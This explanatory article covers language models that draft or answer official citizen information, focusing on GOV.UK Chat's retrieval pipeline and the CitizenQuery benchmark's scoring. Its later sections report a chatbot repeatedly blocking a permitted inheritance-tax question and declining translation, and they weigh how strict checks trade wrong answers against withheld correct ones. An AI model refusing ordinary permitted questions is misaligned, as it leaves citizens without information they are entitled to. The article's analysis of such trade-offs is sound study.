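# Language models and official information for citizens: accuracy, accessibility and review before publication

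## Official information, its readers and the two ways of using language models

Public authorities tell people what they can claim, what they owe and what deadlines they must meet. Tax offices, benefit agencies, immigration services and city halls do this through web pages, leaflets, forms and letters, and some of them now use language models for part of the work. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Staff can use a model to draft or simplify a text, then check the result themselves before publishing it. An authority can also let a model answer the public directly through a chat window. Both uses might give more people information they can use, but might also misinform some of them.

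### What an error can cost

Administrative information for citizens includes eligibility rules (who may claim a housing allowance, and up to what income), deadlines for tax returns or objections, instructions for forms, lists of the documents a permit office requires, and letters that announce a decision about one person. A citizen query is a question from a member of the public about any of this information. Much of the information consists of conditions. For example, a tenant gets the allowance if the rent is below a limit, unless someone else in the household already receives another benefit. A text that leaves out the "unless" clause can mislead readers even if nearly every other word is right.

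People use such information to decide whether to act. Someone who reads, wrongly, that part-time workers cannot claim a benefit will probably not claim it. Because the agency never receives an application, there is no refusal to appeal against and no record of the loss. If someone is wrongly told that they can claim, the error tends to surface sooner, because their application is refused or they receive money and later have to pay it back. A wrong deadline can do more damage than either error, and the person may never learn that a web page was at fault. In many legal systems, even a mistaken decision becomes final once the time for objecting has run out, and a late tax return can bring a fine.

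Correct information can still leave readers worse off if they do not understand it. *Leichte Sprache*, a 2025 guide to writing simply from Germany's labour ministry, the Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, warns that people who cannot follow an application form may end up with less money.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from the training text. After "Applications must reach the office by 31", the word "March" may get a high probability because many documents contain that phrase, even if this office has set a different deadline. The procedure itself does not compare the finished sentence with the regulations. Developers train models further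 to follow instructions and to indicate more often that they lack information, and they can add official documents to the input. These measures reduce false statements but do not eliminate them.

Hallucination is the usual term for a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The model states a hallucinated deadline in the same confident, grammatical prose as a correct one, so readers cannot detect the error from the style.

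Language models also hallucinate when they only have to reword a source text, the official page or document on which their output is based. In *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025*, Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego (2025) had small models rewrite Spanish municipal news in simpler language. Given a basic instruction and no worked examples, Meta's Llama 3.2 got dates wrong and changed "2000 people" to "many people". Better instructions, worked examples and a switch to Google's Gemma 3 reduced the errors. Both models were much smaller than those now used in commercial chatbots, so the experiment does not show current error rates. But readers of official letters most need to get dates and numbers right, and a wrong one is hard to spot without the source text.

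### Drafting for staff and answering the public

*SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafting tool. The user pastes in a text or uploads a document and chooses one of five audiences, from scientists to the general public. A language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, then writes a simpler version. In an expert mode, the user can click a word to see synonyms or a definition, or select a sentence to compare rewordings at several levels of difficulty. The tool therefore relies on an editor who knows what the text should convey.

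Their own demonstration shows why the editor matters. The source text, the summary of a research paper on image recognition, gives the program's error rates by two measures. In the version for the general public, the program makes a mistake "37.5% of the top time", which means nothing. Šveřepa and El Amrani, in *We Want to Understand the World We Live In*, make the same complaint from the readers' side, that some organisations use AI to write plain-language documents that do not always make sense. An attentive editor will notice a nonsensical phrase, but a wrong date that looks plausible is harder to catch.

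Cost is one reason to try machine drafts. Easy Language is the most strongly simplified form of official text. PHBern's *Leitfaden Leichte Sprache* (2026), a guide from the teacher-training university in Bern, gives a price of 150 to 300 francs per standard page of 1,650 characters for a professional translation into Easy Language, including a check by readers from the target group. An authority with 500 such pages would pay 75,000 to 150,000 francs for one language, and would pay again whenever the rules changed. Swiss authorities often need three languages. The second volume of *Ratgeber Leichte Sprache*, a guide from the German labour ministry (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales), has a chapter on artificial intelligence with advice on translation projects that use AI programs, so the ministry evidently expects its readers to use the technology.

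Language models can also answer the public live, through a chatbot. A web page describes the general rule, while a citizen usually asks about one case, such as that of a student with a part-time job or a tenant who moved in the middle of the month. The model composes an answer at any hour, often in the citizen's own language. It may word the answer differently for the next person who asks the same question, and the substance can change with the wording.

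The same model can do both jobs, but they differ in whether a responsible person reads the text before the citizen does. An error that the editor of a published page misses reaches every visitor, but any of them can report it, and one correction fixes the page for everyone. A chatbot's error appears in a single conversation. The authority may store the conversations and read some of them later, but by then the citizen may already have missed the deadline or dropped the claim.

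### Who the readers are

Limited literacy means reading skills too weak to cope with ordinary official texts. The cause may be poor schooling, a learning disability, dementia, or the fact that the reader is still learning the language. These readers do not all need the same text. PHBern advises against asking migrants without a disability to check texts meant for people with cognitive disabilities, even when both groups read at the same level.

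The best international figures on adult literacy come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the survey, and 31 countries and economies took part in the 2023 round. The survey scores literacy from 0 to 500 points and divides the scale into levels. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below, ranging from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile.

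| Literacy level | Share of adults (OECD average) | What adults at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 9% | Understand single sentences; most can also read a short, simple paragraph |
| Level 1 | 17% | Find clearly signposted information on one page of up to a few hundred words |
| Level 2 | 31% | Use longer texts and simple websites, and take more than one condition into account |
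| Level 3 | 31% | Combine information from long or dense texts and disregard what is irrelevant |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 12% | Draw conclusions from long, complex texts, often with conditional information |

Ordinary official prose is demanding when measured against these descriptions. To understand the housing allowance, with its rent limit and its exception, a reader has to keep two conditions in mind at once, which the survey associates with Level 2 or higher. Conditional information becomes a regular part of the test only at Level 4, which about one adult in eight reaches. The 26% figure therefore probably underestimates how many people have trouble with a typical page of rules.

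A later OECD report, *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, published in July 2026, gives a larger figure of 31%, but this counts everyone with weak literacy or weak numeracy. Adults in this group typically struggle to understand simple instructions and fill out basic forms.

Few low-skilled adults are unable to read at all. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, in the same 2026 publication, reports that most can tell whether a simple sentence makes sense, but more slowly and less reliably than stronger readers. Adults at Level 1 need about 6 seconds per sentence, against about 4 for the strongest readers, and the effort of decoding leaves less attention for the meaning. Over a page of forty sentences, this loss of attention is a more serious handicap than the delay when an exception comes in the last line.

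Language background accounts for part of the problem. Migrants make up 38% of the weakest group of readers on average, and over 80% in Norway and Sweden. The survey also counted people who knew too little of the national language to take the test, and estimated their scores from their background. OECD figures show that 31% of these people had a qualification beyond secondary school, so a nurse or an engineer who arrived last year can have limited literacy in the national language.

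*Study compares development of low writing and reading skills in Germany* (Hofmann, 2025) reports that 20% of adults in Germany, or 10.6 million people, had low literacy in 2023. The share was 18% in 2012, but the researchers treat the difference as no real change. The University of Hamburg's *LEVEL ONE PIAAC 2023 Germany* (2025) adds that a third of these adults were between 55 and 65 and that 47% were born abroad. The survey excludes people over 65 and therefore most pensioners, who depend heavily on official letters. Estimates also vary with the test and the cut-off. The labour ministry's guide puts the number of people in Germany who cannot read well at only about 6 million.

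Most adults with low literacy in Germany read messages regularly. Grotlüschen, Buddeberg and colleagues (2026), in *PIAAC Dekade*, found that 75.5% of them read letters, notes or emails at least once a week outside work, up from 59.7% in 2012. Among other adults, the figure was 93.8%. The question covered private messages as well as official ones, so the results do not show how well people cope with a letter from an authority.

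### Plain language and Easy Language

Authorities have two established ways of writing for these readers. Plain language uses clear wording, structure and design for the general public. Easy Language is a more strongly simplified, rule-based form for people with cognitive or reading disabilities. English speakers also call it easy read or easy-to-read; the German name is Leichte Sprache and the French one FALC. An invented sentence from a benefit notice shows the difference. The official form might run:

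> Failure to notify the office of a change in household income within 14 days of its occurrence may result in suspension of the supplement.

In plain language:

> If your household income changes, tell us within 14 days. If you do not, we may stop paying your supplement for a time.

In Easy Language, with one statement to a line:

> If the people in your home start to get more or less money, you must tell us within 14 days, starting on the day of the change. If you tell us too late, we may stop your extra money for some time.

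The Easy version is longer because it explains "household income" and "occurrence" and puts each condition on its own line. The writer also has to make choices. For example, "extra money" is easier to understand than "supplement", but a reader who receives several benefits may wonder which one it means.

Simplifying real texts involves similar trade-offs. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (Bott, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) includes a sentence from Barcelona's city hall about correcting personal data. The professional translator split it into four, replaced the Catalan for "rectify" with "change or correct", and put the example of a misspelled name in its own sentence. The original ends by reserving the right to correction under data protection rules. The Easy version keeps the right but omits the rules, so the reader no longer learns where the right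 comes from.

The main international standard for plain language is ISO 24495-1:2023. Moreno and Martínez (2026) summarise its principles in *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*. The intended readers should be able to find the information easily, understand it and use it, whatever the language or subject. A page of short sentences would therefore fail the standard if the deadline were at the bottom, where readers could easily miss it.

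The standards for Easy Language go into much more detail. DIN SPEC 33429, published in March 2025, contains recommendations for German. Its purpose, as Beyer and Nietzio (2025), in *Empfehlungen für Deutsche Leichte Sprache*, explain, is to help authorities meet their legal duties to provide information in this form. The labour ministry commissioned it, and the rules in the ministry's guide match it:

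- Each sentence makes one statement, and subordinate clauses should go.
- Writers use familiar words, and the same word for the same thing throughout.
- They avoid the passive, the genitive and the subjunctive. "It might rain tomorrow" becomes "Maybe it will rain tomorrow".
- They avoid negatives, because people with learning difficulties often overlook the word "not". Where a prohibition needs one, the word goes in bold.
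- They may reorder the source text, add explanations and leave out what is unimportant.
- People with learning difficulties should check the result.

The Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales says that the rules sometimes conflict, for instance when an active verb makes a sentence longer. The writer must then decide which version is easier to understand. The writer also needs judgement and knowledge of the law to leave out only what is unimportant, because an exception that affects only a few people still matters to them.

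The European guidelines, Inclusion Europe's *Information for all* (2010), are older than the German ones. People from eight countries wrote them in a project on adult education for people with intellectual disabilities. Many of their rules, such as one idea per sentence and active verbs, resemble the German ones, and they add instructions on layout, including large type and a new line for every sentence. They tell writers to always involve people with intellectual disabilities in making the text.

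The two sets of rules differ on numbers. Inclusion Europe asks writers to avoid percentages and big numbers where they can and to write "few" or "many" instead. *Easy to read*, a short sheet published by the EU Publications Office in 2026, repeats this advice. The German guide prefers rounding and explaining, so 14,795 people become almost 15 thousand, and 25 percent becomes one person in four. Ayesh and colleagues counted a model's change from "2000 people" to "many people" as a hallucination, although it follows the European rule. This difference hardly matters in a report on a village festival. In a text on income limits, however, "not much money" would leave readers unable to tell whether they qualify, and the same European guidelines also require that people get all the information they need.

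Bott and colleagues point out that "easy-to-read" is not a protected term, so a text can carry the label even if its writer followed none of these rules and no one from the intended readership has seen it.

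## How a government chatbot produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the mobile app of GOV.UK, the British government's website. It answers citizens' questions from the site's guidance, and no official reads an answer before the user does. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, built a first prototype in July 2023 and officially launched the chatbot on 14 May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks since a soft launch that spring.

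One of the screenshots in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) shows a user asking "How can I apply for free childcare?" The question is short, but the right answer depends on who is asking. Two GOV.UK guides, *Free Childcare for Working Parents* and *15 hours free childcare for 3 and 4-year-olds*, give these routes:

| Who is asking | How to apply |
|---|---|
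| Working parents in England with a child aged 9 months to 4 years | Online, through a childcare account; successful applicants get an 11-digit code for their childcare provider |
| Foster parents who also have paid work outside fostering | Through their social worker and local authority, not online |
| Working parents of a child aged 2 to 3 who get extra support, for example because of a low income | Through the local council first |
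| Any parent in England with a child aged 3 or 4, for 15 hours a week | Through the childcare provider or local council |
| Parents in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland | Through different schemes |

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The developers use the Claude models of the American company Anthropic unchanged and add passages from GOV.UK to the input each time someone asks a question. In the comments on the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the lead data scientist recommends the method especially for information that changes daily. When a rule changes, an official can edit the page without anyone having to retrain the model.

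*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an account by the Government Digital Service's engineers, appeared the day after the launch. It covers their work up to the version they tested in the app in 2025.

### Preparing the pages

Before anyone asks a question, a program selects the pages that the chatbot can use as sources. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and many would be useless or unsuitable. The program filters them by metadata, such as document type, and removes whole types that are likely to contain personal data. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, puts the remainder at about 100,000 pages. If the filter removes a page that a citizen needs, the chatbot cannot use that page in its answer.

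The program then splits the pages into passages, each usually consisting of one heading and the text under it. In the first experiment, in 2023, it handled whole pages, and some questions went unanswered because the page was too long for the model. DSIT counted roughly 700,000 passages, or about seven per page.

Splitting a page into passages can separate a sentence from the condition that limits it. The childcare guide contains the sentence "You cannot use the online application to get free childcare" under the heading "If they're being fostered by you". Without the heading, the sentence would be false for nearly every parent. The engineers therefore keep the heading structure when they split a page, and give the model each passage with the headings above it and a description of its page.

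Headings do not help when a condition is in a different part of the guide. For example, nobody qualifies for the working parents' scheme if their own or their partner's adjusted net income, a tax measure of income, is expected to exceed £100,000 for the year. The guide gives this limit in its chapter on eligibility but not in its chapter on applying, which matches the citizen's question better. The chatbot needs a passage from each chapter to answer the question and include the limit.

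### Interpreting the question

A program first checks the question for patterns that match personal data. If it finds sixteen digits in a row, for instance, it treats them as a card number, rejects the message and tells the user. A separate check, which the engineers call a pre-generation guardrail, blocks inappropriate questions. It is also meant to stop jailbreaking, which is an attempt to trick the model into a harmful or inappropriate response. Users made 508 jailbreaking attempts in the two public pilots, and according to the Government Digital Service none succeeded.

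A language model then sorts the message by what the user seems to want. "Hi, how are you?" is a greeting and needs no search. If the user requests advice, the chatbot explains what it cannot do and suggests another way forward. The childcare question is about information that GOV.UK contains, so the chatbot runs a search, unless the model first selects a clarifying question. The developers define the possible responses, but the model selects among them without a fixed sequence of rules. It can therefore handle unusual wording, but it can also mistake a request for information for a request for advice.

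*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official page for users, says that the chatbot also uses earlier messages as context for interpreting new questions, and that people who change the subject get more accurate answers if they clear the old chat. Someone who asks about free childcare just after asking about fostering allowances may want the rules for foster parents, or may be asking on behalf of a neighbour.

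### Finding passages by meaning

A keyword search looks for the user's words, so it works badly when a parent types "help with nursery fees" and the official term is "free childcare". GOV.UK Chat uses semantic search, which compares meanings. A second kind of model, called an embedding model (here Amazon's Titan), converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Its developers trained it so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program stores the vectors of all passages in advance, converts the question in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest vectors.

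A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, each a list of *n* numbers, the formula is:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The program multiplies the first number in the question's vector by the first number in the passage's vector, does the same for each later pair and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of the question's vector, |*q*|, is the square root of *q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₙ². Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the vectors' directions. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

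This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, the first standing roughly for "childcare" and the second for "applying". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, without such clear meanings. The question's vector is (4, 3), which has a length of 5.

- A passage on applying for a passport is (0, 5). The cosine is (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 0.60.
- The general passage on applying for free childcare is (3, 4). The cosine is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96.
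- The passage for foster parents is (8, 6), which has a length of 10. The cosine is (4×8 + 3×6) / (5×10) = 1.00.

The search correctly ranks the passage about passports last. But it ranks the passage for foster parents first, although that passage would misdirect most people who ask. The passage ranks first because it is about applying for free childcare, and the cosine measures only how closely the subjects match, not whether the rule applies to the person asking.

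The engineers add a second ranking by document type. They reviewed all the types on GOV.UK and worked with content design specialists to give each a weight, so that current and relevant guidance moves up the list. This helps when an old announcement uses the same words as the current guide. It cannot distinguish the foster parents' passage from the general one, because both come from the same guide and so have the same document type.

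The team has also experimented with hybrid search, which adds keyword matching and can help with exact terms such as "UTR" (Unique Taxpayer Reference). It has tried cross-encoders too, which read a question and a passage together instead of comparing a separate vector for each. The Government Digital Service says that some edge cases remain and that it is still developing the search.

### Writing and checking the answer

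The model receives the question and the best passages in labelled fields, with an instruction to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance. In the 2025 pilot the model was Claude Sonnet 4. For the childcare question, a good answer would name the working parents' scheme, state that it applies in England, explain the childcare account and the code, and mention the other routes.

Even when instructed to use only GOV.UK guidance, the model can fill a gap with a plausible rule from its training, merge the conditions of two schemes or omit an exception for brevity. It can also invent a web address, since official addresses follow patterns that are easy to imitate. According to the engineers, the structured format ensures that the model cites the content it used and avoids invented links. A program can enforce this by accepting only a passage's label from the model and looking up the address itself.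 Even then, a real link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence next to it.

Omissions are harder to prevent. *The model is not the service* (2026), by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, recounts a test by *The Times* on Tax-Free Childcare, a related scheme that also has a £100,000 limit. The newspaper asked whether a person would stay eligible if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly said they would, because no upper limit affected them at that level. This may be literally correct, since the limit excludes only people with more than £100,000. But the answer did not mention the limit, so the user would not learn that one more pound of income could end their entitlement.

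*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes a more serious error. The group's tax specialists asked whether capital gains tax is due when someone gives a house to their sister, and the chatbot answered that no tax would arise. Tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. An outside tester sees only the finished answer and cannot tell whether the search missed the relevant passage or the model failed to use it. The developers need to know which, because improving the model's instructions will not help if the search never retrieved the passage.

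Before the user sees an answer, a language model checks it. DSIT describes this check as a filter for language, tone, quality and any advice the answer might contain. A clear and polite answer that leaves out an income limit could meet all of these criteria. The transparency record lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the only language model in the system, so the model that checks the answer probably has some of the same weaknesses as the one that wrote it.

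Citizens have to do the remaining check themselves. Under the heading "Human review", DSIT explains that users see which pages the answer draws on and that the chatbot encourages them to verify it there. Staff examine stored conversations only afterwards. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), which still calls the chatbot experimental, confirms that every answer comes with links and that one of three introductory screens warns about mistakes. The links make checking easier for people who can read the guidance, but many people turn to a chatbot because they find the guidance difficult.

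### How small failures multiply

A good answer requires every step to work. The success rate of the whole chain is the product *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ, where each *s* is the success rate of one step among the questions that passed all the earlier steps. The rates in this table are invented and do not describe GOV.UK Chat.

| Step | Success rate (invented) | Questions still on course |
|---|---|---|
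| The index contains the right page, and the page is current | 98% | 98% |
| The program interprets the question correctly | 97% | 95% |
| The search finds all the passages needed | 95% | 90% |
| The model states the rule with every condition that matters | 93% | 84% |
| The final check lets the good answer through | 98% | 82% |

Each step fails at most 7 times in 100, but 18 questions in 100 go wrong. Raising the weakest step's success rate from 93% to 98% would raise the overall rate to about 87%. Even if all five steps succeeded 98% of the time, nearly one question in ten would still go wrong. The published accuracy figure for GOV.UK Chat, 90%, covers the whole process and does not show which step needs work, so the engineers also test the components separately.

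In some respects, the real process tolerates errors better than the table suggests. The model receives several passages, so the best one does not have to rank first. A later step can also stop an earlier error, as when the final check blocks a wrong answer. Some failures also do more harm than others. If the last step blocks a good answer, the user knows that they have no answer, whereas a missing condition leaves them with a wrong answer that looks complete.

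### When the official page is at fault

An answer is grounded when the passages given to the model support every statement in it. The Government Digital Service judges answers by six criteria, including groundedness and factual accuracy. It tests factual accuracy by verifying all facts against GOV.UK sources, so an answer that repeats an error from an official page meets both criteria.

Pages go out of date. An earlier version of the childcare guide, *Get free childcare if you're working*, listed 15 hours a week for children under three, with an increase to 30 due in September 2025. It also required only one parent on shared parental leave to return to work within a month of the start of term, whereas the current version requires both to return. A couple who planned their leave around a faithful summary of the old page could lose a term of free childcare.

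In *Pilot Technical Architecture*, a design decision from March 2024, the developers chose to follow GOV.UK's publishing feed instead of a database that might be several days behind, so that a change to a page reaches the search index almost at once. If the responsible department has not yet corrected an error on a page, the index will contain the same error.

Official pages can also be incomplete. To qualify for free childcare, parents must expect to earn a minimum amount that depends on their age. The table in *Free Childcare for Working Parents* has one row for people "Over 21 years" and another for people aged 18 to 20. Read strictly, it has no row for someone who is exactly 21. An example further down the page uses the phrase "21 or over", so a careful reader can work out that the first row includes them. A model might use the example to choose the right row, or it might choose the wrong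 one, and either answer would cite the correct page.

A government web page can state the official rule correctly and still mislead people about what happens in practice. In a blog post on government chatbots, drmadhushan gives the example of passports in Sri Lanka. On its website on 3 November 2025, the immigration department promised normal delivery within one month, but officers often advised people to allow three. A chatbot that relies on the website will give the shorter time without a caveat, and someone may book a flight based on it. The post gives no figures on actual delivery times, so it is unclear how often passports took longer than a month. Better search or generation would not reveal the discrepancy, because the officers' advice is not in the source text.

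drmadhushan suggests adding reliable discussion forums to the sources and having the chatbot express uncertainty when information conflicts. Forums might have revealed the longer wait, but they also contain rumours and outdated advice, and the same post warns against citing unverified blogs. Expressing uncertainty works only if both versions reach the model. With the website as its sole source, it would find no conflict to report. The department could solve the problem more directly by publishing the waiting time that its officers give at the counter.

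### Asking back, answering in part and declining

Even with perfect sources, a chatbot can't give a single correct answer to "How can I apply for free childcare?" because the question doesn't include enough information. The designers can let the chatbot ask for the missing facts, give a general or partial answer, or decline to answer.

Clarifying questions address the ambiguity that can lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer or none. In the 2023 experiment, the Government Digital Service observed few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. In the later web pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, and the team then enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* describes a government team's examination of 200 real question-and-answer pairs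 from a system connected to GOV.UK. The team found that answering immediately can result in misunderstood needs, redundant information and dead ends.

For the childcare question, the chatbot could ask where the family lives, how old the child is, whether the parents work and whether they are fostering. Each reply rules out some routes, but having to answer four questions before getting any help would drive some people away. Answers already took an average of 10.7 seconds in the pilots, and Kowalczyk acknowledges that it is hard to tailor them without adding steps. Users may also be unable to reply, since many parents know their salary but not their adjusted net income. A designer might therefore ask only about facts that change the answer for many people, such as the country and the child's age, and state the rarer exceptions in the answer.

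When GOV.UK does not contain a complete answer, the chatbot is supposed to offer what it can and point to the closest guidance. This works if the user notices that something is missing. LITRG asked whether a person with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter heating payment. The answer began with a plain "No" and only later suggested checking whether the person's total taxable income was over the £35,000 threshold. Someone whose small rental income took them over the threshold would have been misled if they had read only the first line.

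The consumer organisation Which? found that the chatbot gave an incomplete answer about tax on rental income, with no warning that it was incomplete. The answer correctly included the £1,000 allowance and the deadline for registering, but left out that landlords must choose between claiming the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with a large repair bill could therefore pay too much tax.

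Abstention, or declining to answer, avoids a false statement but leaves the citizen without help. The Government Digital Service prefers it to misleading information when guidance is limited or a question is out of scope. How often a chatbot abstains depends partly on how strict its checks are. In an invented example, a model drafts 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. A mild check blocks 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, while a strict check blocks 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones. The strict check halves the number of wrong answers that reach the public, from 40 to 20, but 135 more people fail to get a correct one. That may be worthwhile for questions about visa deadlines but not for questions about library opening hours.

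A tester for Which? could not get an answer when she asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It first replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, the final check blocked the response because it might be unclear, misleading or a form of professional advice, and the chatbot invited her to rephrase. She asked instead how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, but again got no answer. The chatbot also declines to translate, because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers will be accurate. This protects people from mistranslated rules, but those who read little English have to find a translation elsewhere, possibly from another language model without the same checks.

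In the pilots, some users wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal information. The Government Digital Service plans to let the chatbot hand users over to staff in the responsible department, within the same chat. The foster parent who asks about free childcare would need to reach the local authority instead, because foster parents cannot use the national online application.

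## How accurate the answers are and how accuracy is measured

A test of a chatbot's accuracy needs questions, correct answers to compare with the chatbot's, and a scoring rule. Testers choose these differently, so two published percentages rarely measure the same thing.

In February 2026, the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, and its American partners published CitizenQuery-UK. This benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, for testing different models in the same way. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it and how 11 language models scored.

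### From official pages to single claims

The researchers copied the text of 2,781 gov.uk pages and had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, write questions about each page together with the correct answers. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from benefits to driving. Each question is written as if by an imagined person with an age group, a region, a level of education and other traits. The researchers modelled the wording on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit, because questions written by language models tend to be stiffer than real ones. The correct answers average about 500 characters and are the references for scoring.

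The scoring has three steps:

1. A small classifier checks whether the model abstained. Refusals and admissions of ignorance count as abstentions, but an answer with a disclaimer does not. Abstentions receive no score.
2. A language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 in its version with 8 billion parameters, splits each answer into single claims. "Apply online by 31 March" contains two, one about the method and one about the date. The researchers split the references into single facts in the same way.
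3. The same Llama model compares each claim with the facts in the reference and marks it as supported or unsupported.

Let *N* be the number of claims in the answer, *S* the number of those claims that the reference supports, and *K* the number of facts in the reference. The score, called F1@K, combines two quantities:

- precision = *S* / *N*
- capped recall = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

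Precision is the share of the answer's claims that have support. Recall is meant to show how much of the reference the answer covers, and it is capped at 100% because a long answer can have more supported claims than the reference has facts. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

Take the question about applying for free childcare. Suppose the reference contains four facts: working parents in England apply online, they do so through a childcare account, they receive a code, and they give the code to their childcare provider. A model gives this invented answer:

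| Claim in the answer | Supported by the reference? |
|---|---|
| Working parents in England apply online | Yes |
| They use a childcare account | Yes |
| They receive a code | Yes |
| Parents in Scotland can use the same scheme | No |
| Many nurseries have waiting lists | No |

Three of the five claims are supported, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is 3/4 = 0.75 because the answer never explains what to do with the code. F1@K is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

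The claim about Scotland is false and could send a family to the wrong scheme, while the remark about waiting lists is harmless and may well be true. Both lower the score by the same amount, and deleting either one would raise it to 0.75.

F1@K also fails to penalise some repetition, although Majithia and colleagues chose it partly for that purpose. An answer that made one correct claim in four different wordings would have four supported claims out of four, so it would get a perfect score with three of the four facts missing.

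### High averages and a long tail

The researchers tested the four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500 questions and the other models on 7,355 of the questions. They ran the test twice, the second time with three example questions and answers in the prompt to show the expected style. "Extra claims" in the table is the average number of claims in an answer minus the number of facts in the reference.

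| Model | Mean score | Median score | Extra claims | Mean score with examples | Extra claims with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.86 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 | 0.86 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
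| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.0 | 0.78 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 11.8 | 0.75 | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 7.5 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 8.5 | 0.80 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 7.5 |

Every median is higher than the corresponding mean because a minority of very bad answers lowers the mean. This is clearest for ChatGPT o3, where half of the answers scored 0.96 or more, but the published spread implies that the worst quarter averaged at most about 0.46. A citizen who gets a single answer cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

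The Open Data Institute gives examples of wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, so a parent who followed the answer would spend money and worry needlessly. Qwen3 told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. GPT-OSS answered that Guardian's Allowance is only for guardians of a child who has died, when it is for people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

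The models almost never declined to answer. Without examples in the prompt, ten of the eleven abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and Kimi K2 on 1.4%. These rates may be too high, since the classifier wrongly labelled about one in 150 valid answers as an abstention. In its summary of the findings, the Open Data Institute argues that giving no advice is better than giving bad advice.

With examples in the prompt, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The institute concludes that models asked to be brief do not give priority to official information. The evidence for this is weak. Only the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS fell by more than 0.02. The researchers also added examples in the second run instead of asking for shorter answers, and examples can change an answer in other ways. The scoring also somewhat favours length, because a longer answer has more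 chances to reach full recall. An authority that wants short answers would have to test its own system.

### What a score of 0.87 means

It is tempting to read Claude's mean score of 0.87 as 87% correct. Suppose an answer has full recall. F1@K then equals 2*P* / (*P* + 1), where *P* is the precision, and solving for *P* gives:

*P* = 0.87 / (2 − 0.87) = 0.77

An answer that scores 0.87 with a recall of 1 has a precision of 0.77, so 23% of its claims lack support. If the recall is lower, the precision must be higher to produce the same score, so 0.77 is the lowest possible precision for a score of 0.87. An unsupported claim may still be true, since a 500-character reference cannot contain everything relevant on gov.uk.

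Claude's answers contained on average 16.6 more claims than the references, which raises a bigger doubt. Suppose a reference has 8 facts and the answer has 25 claims. A precision of 0.77 would mean that the 8 facts supported 19 claims. If each fact could support only one claim, at most 8 of the 25 would have support, and the score could not exceed 0.48. On that assumption, an answer with 16.6 extra claims would score 0.87 only if the reference contained about 56 facts, or one for every nine characters.

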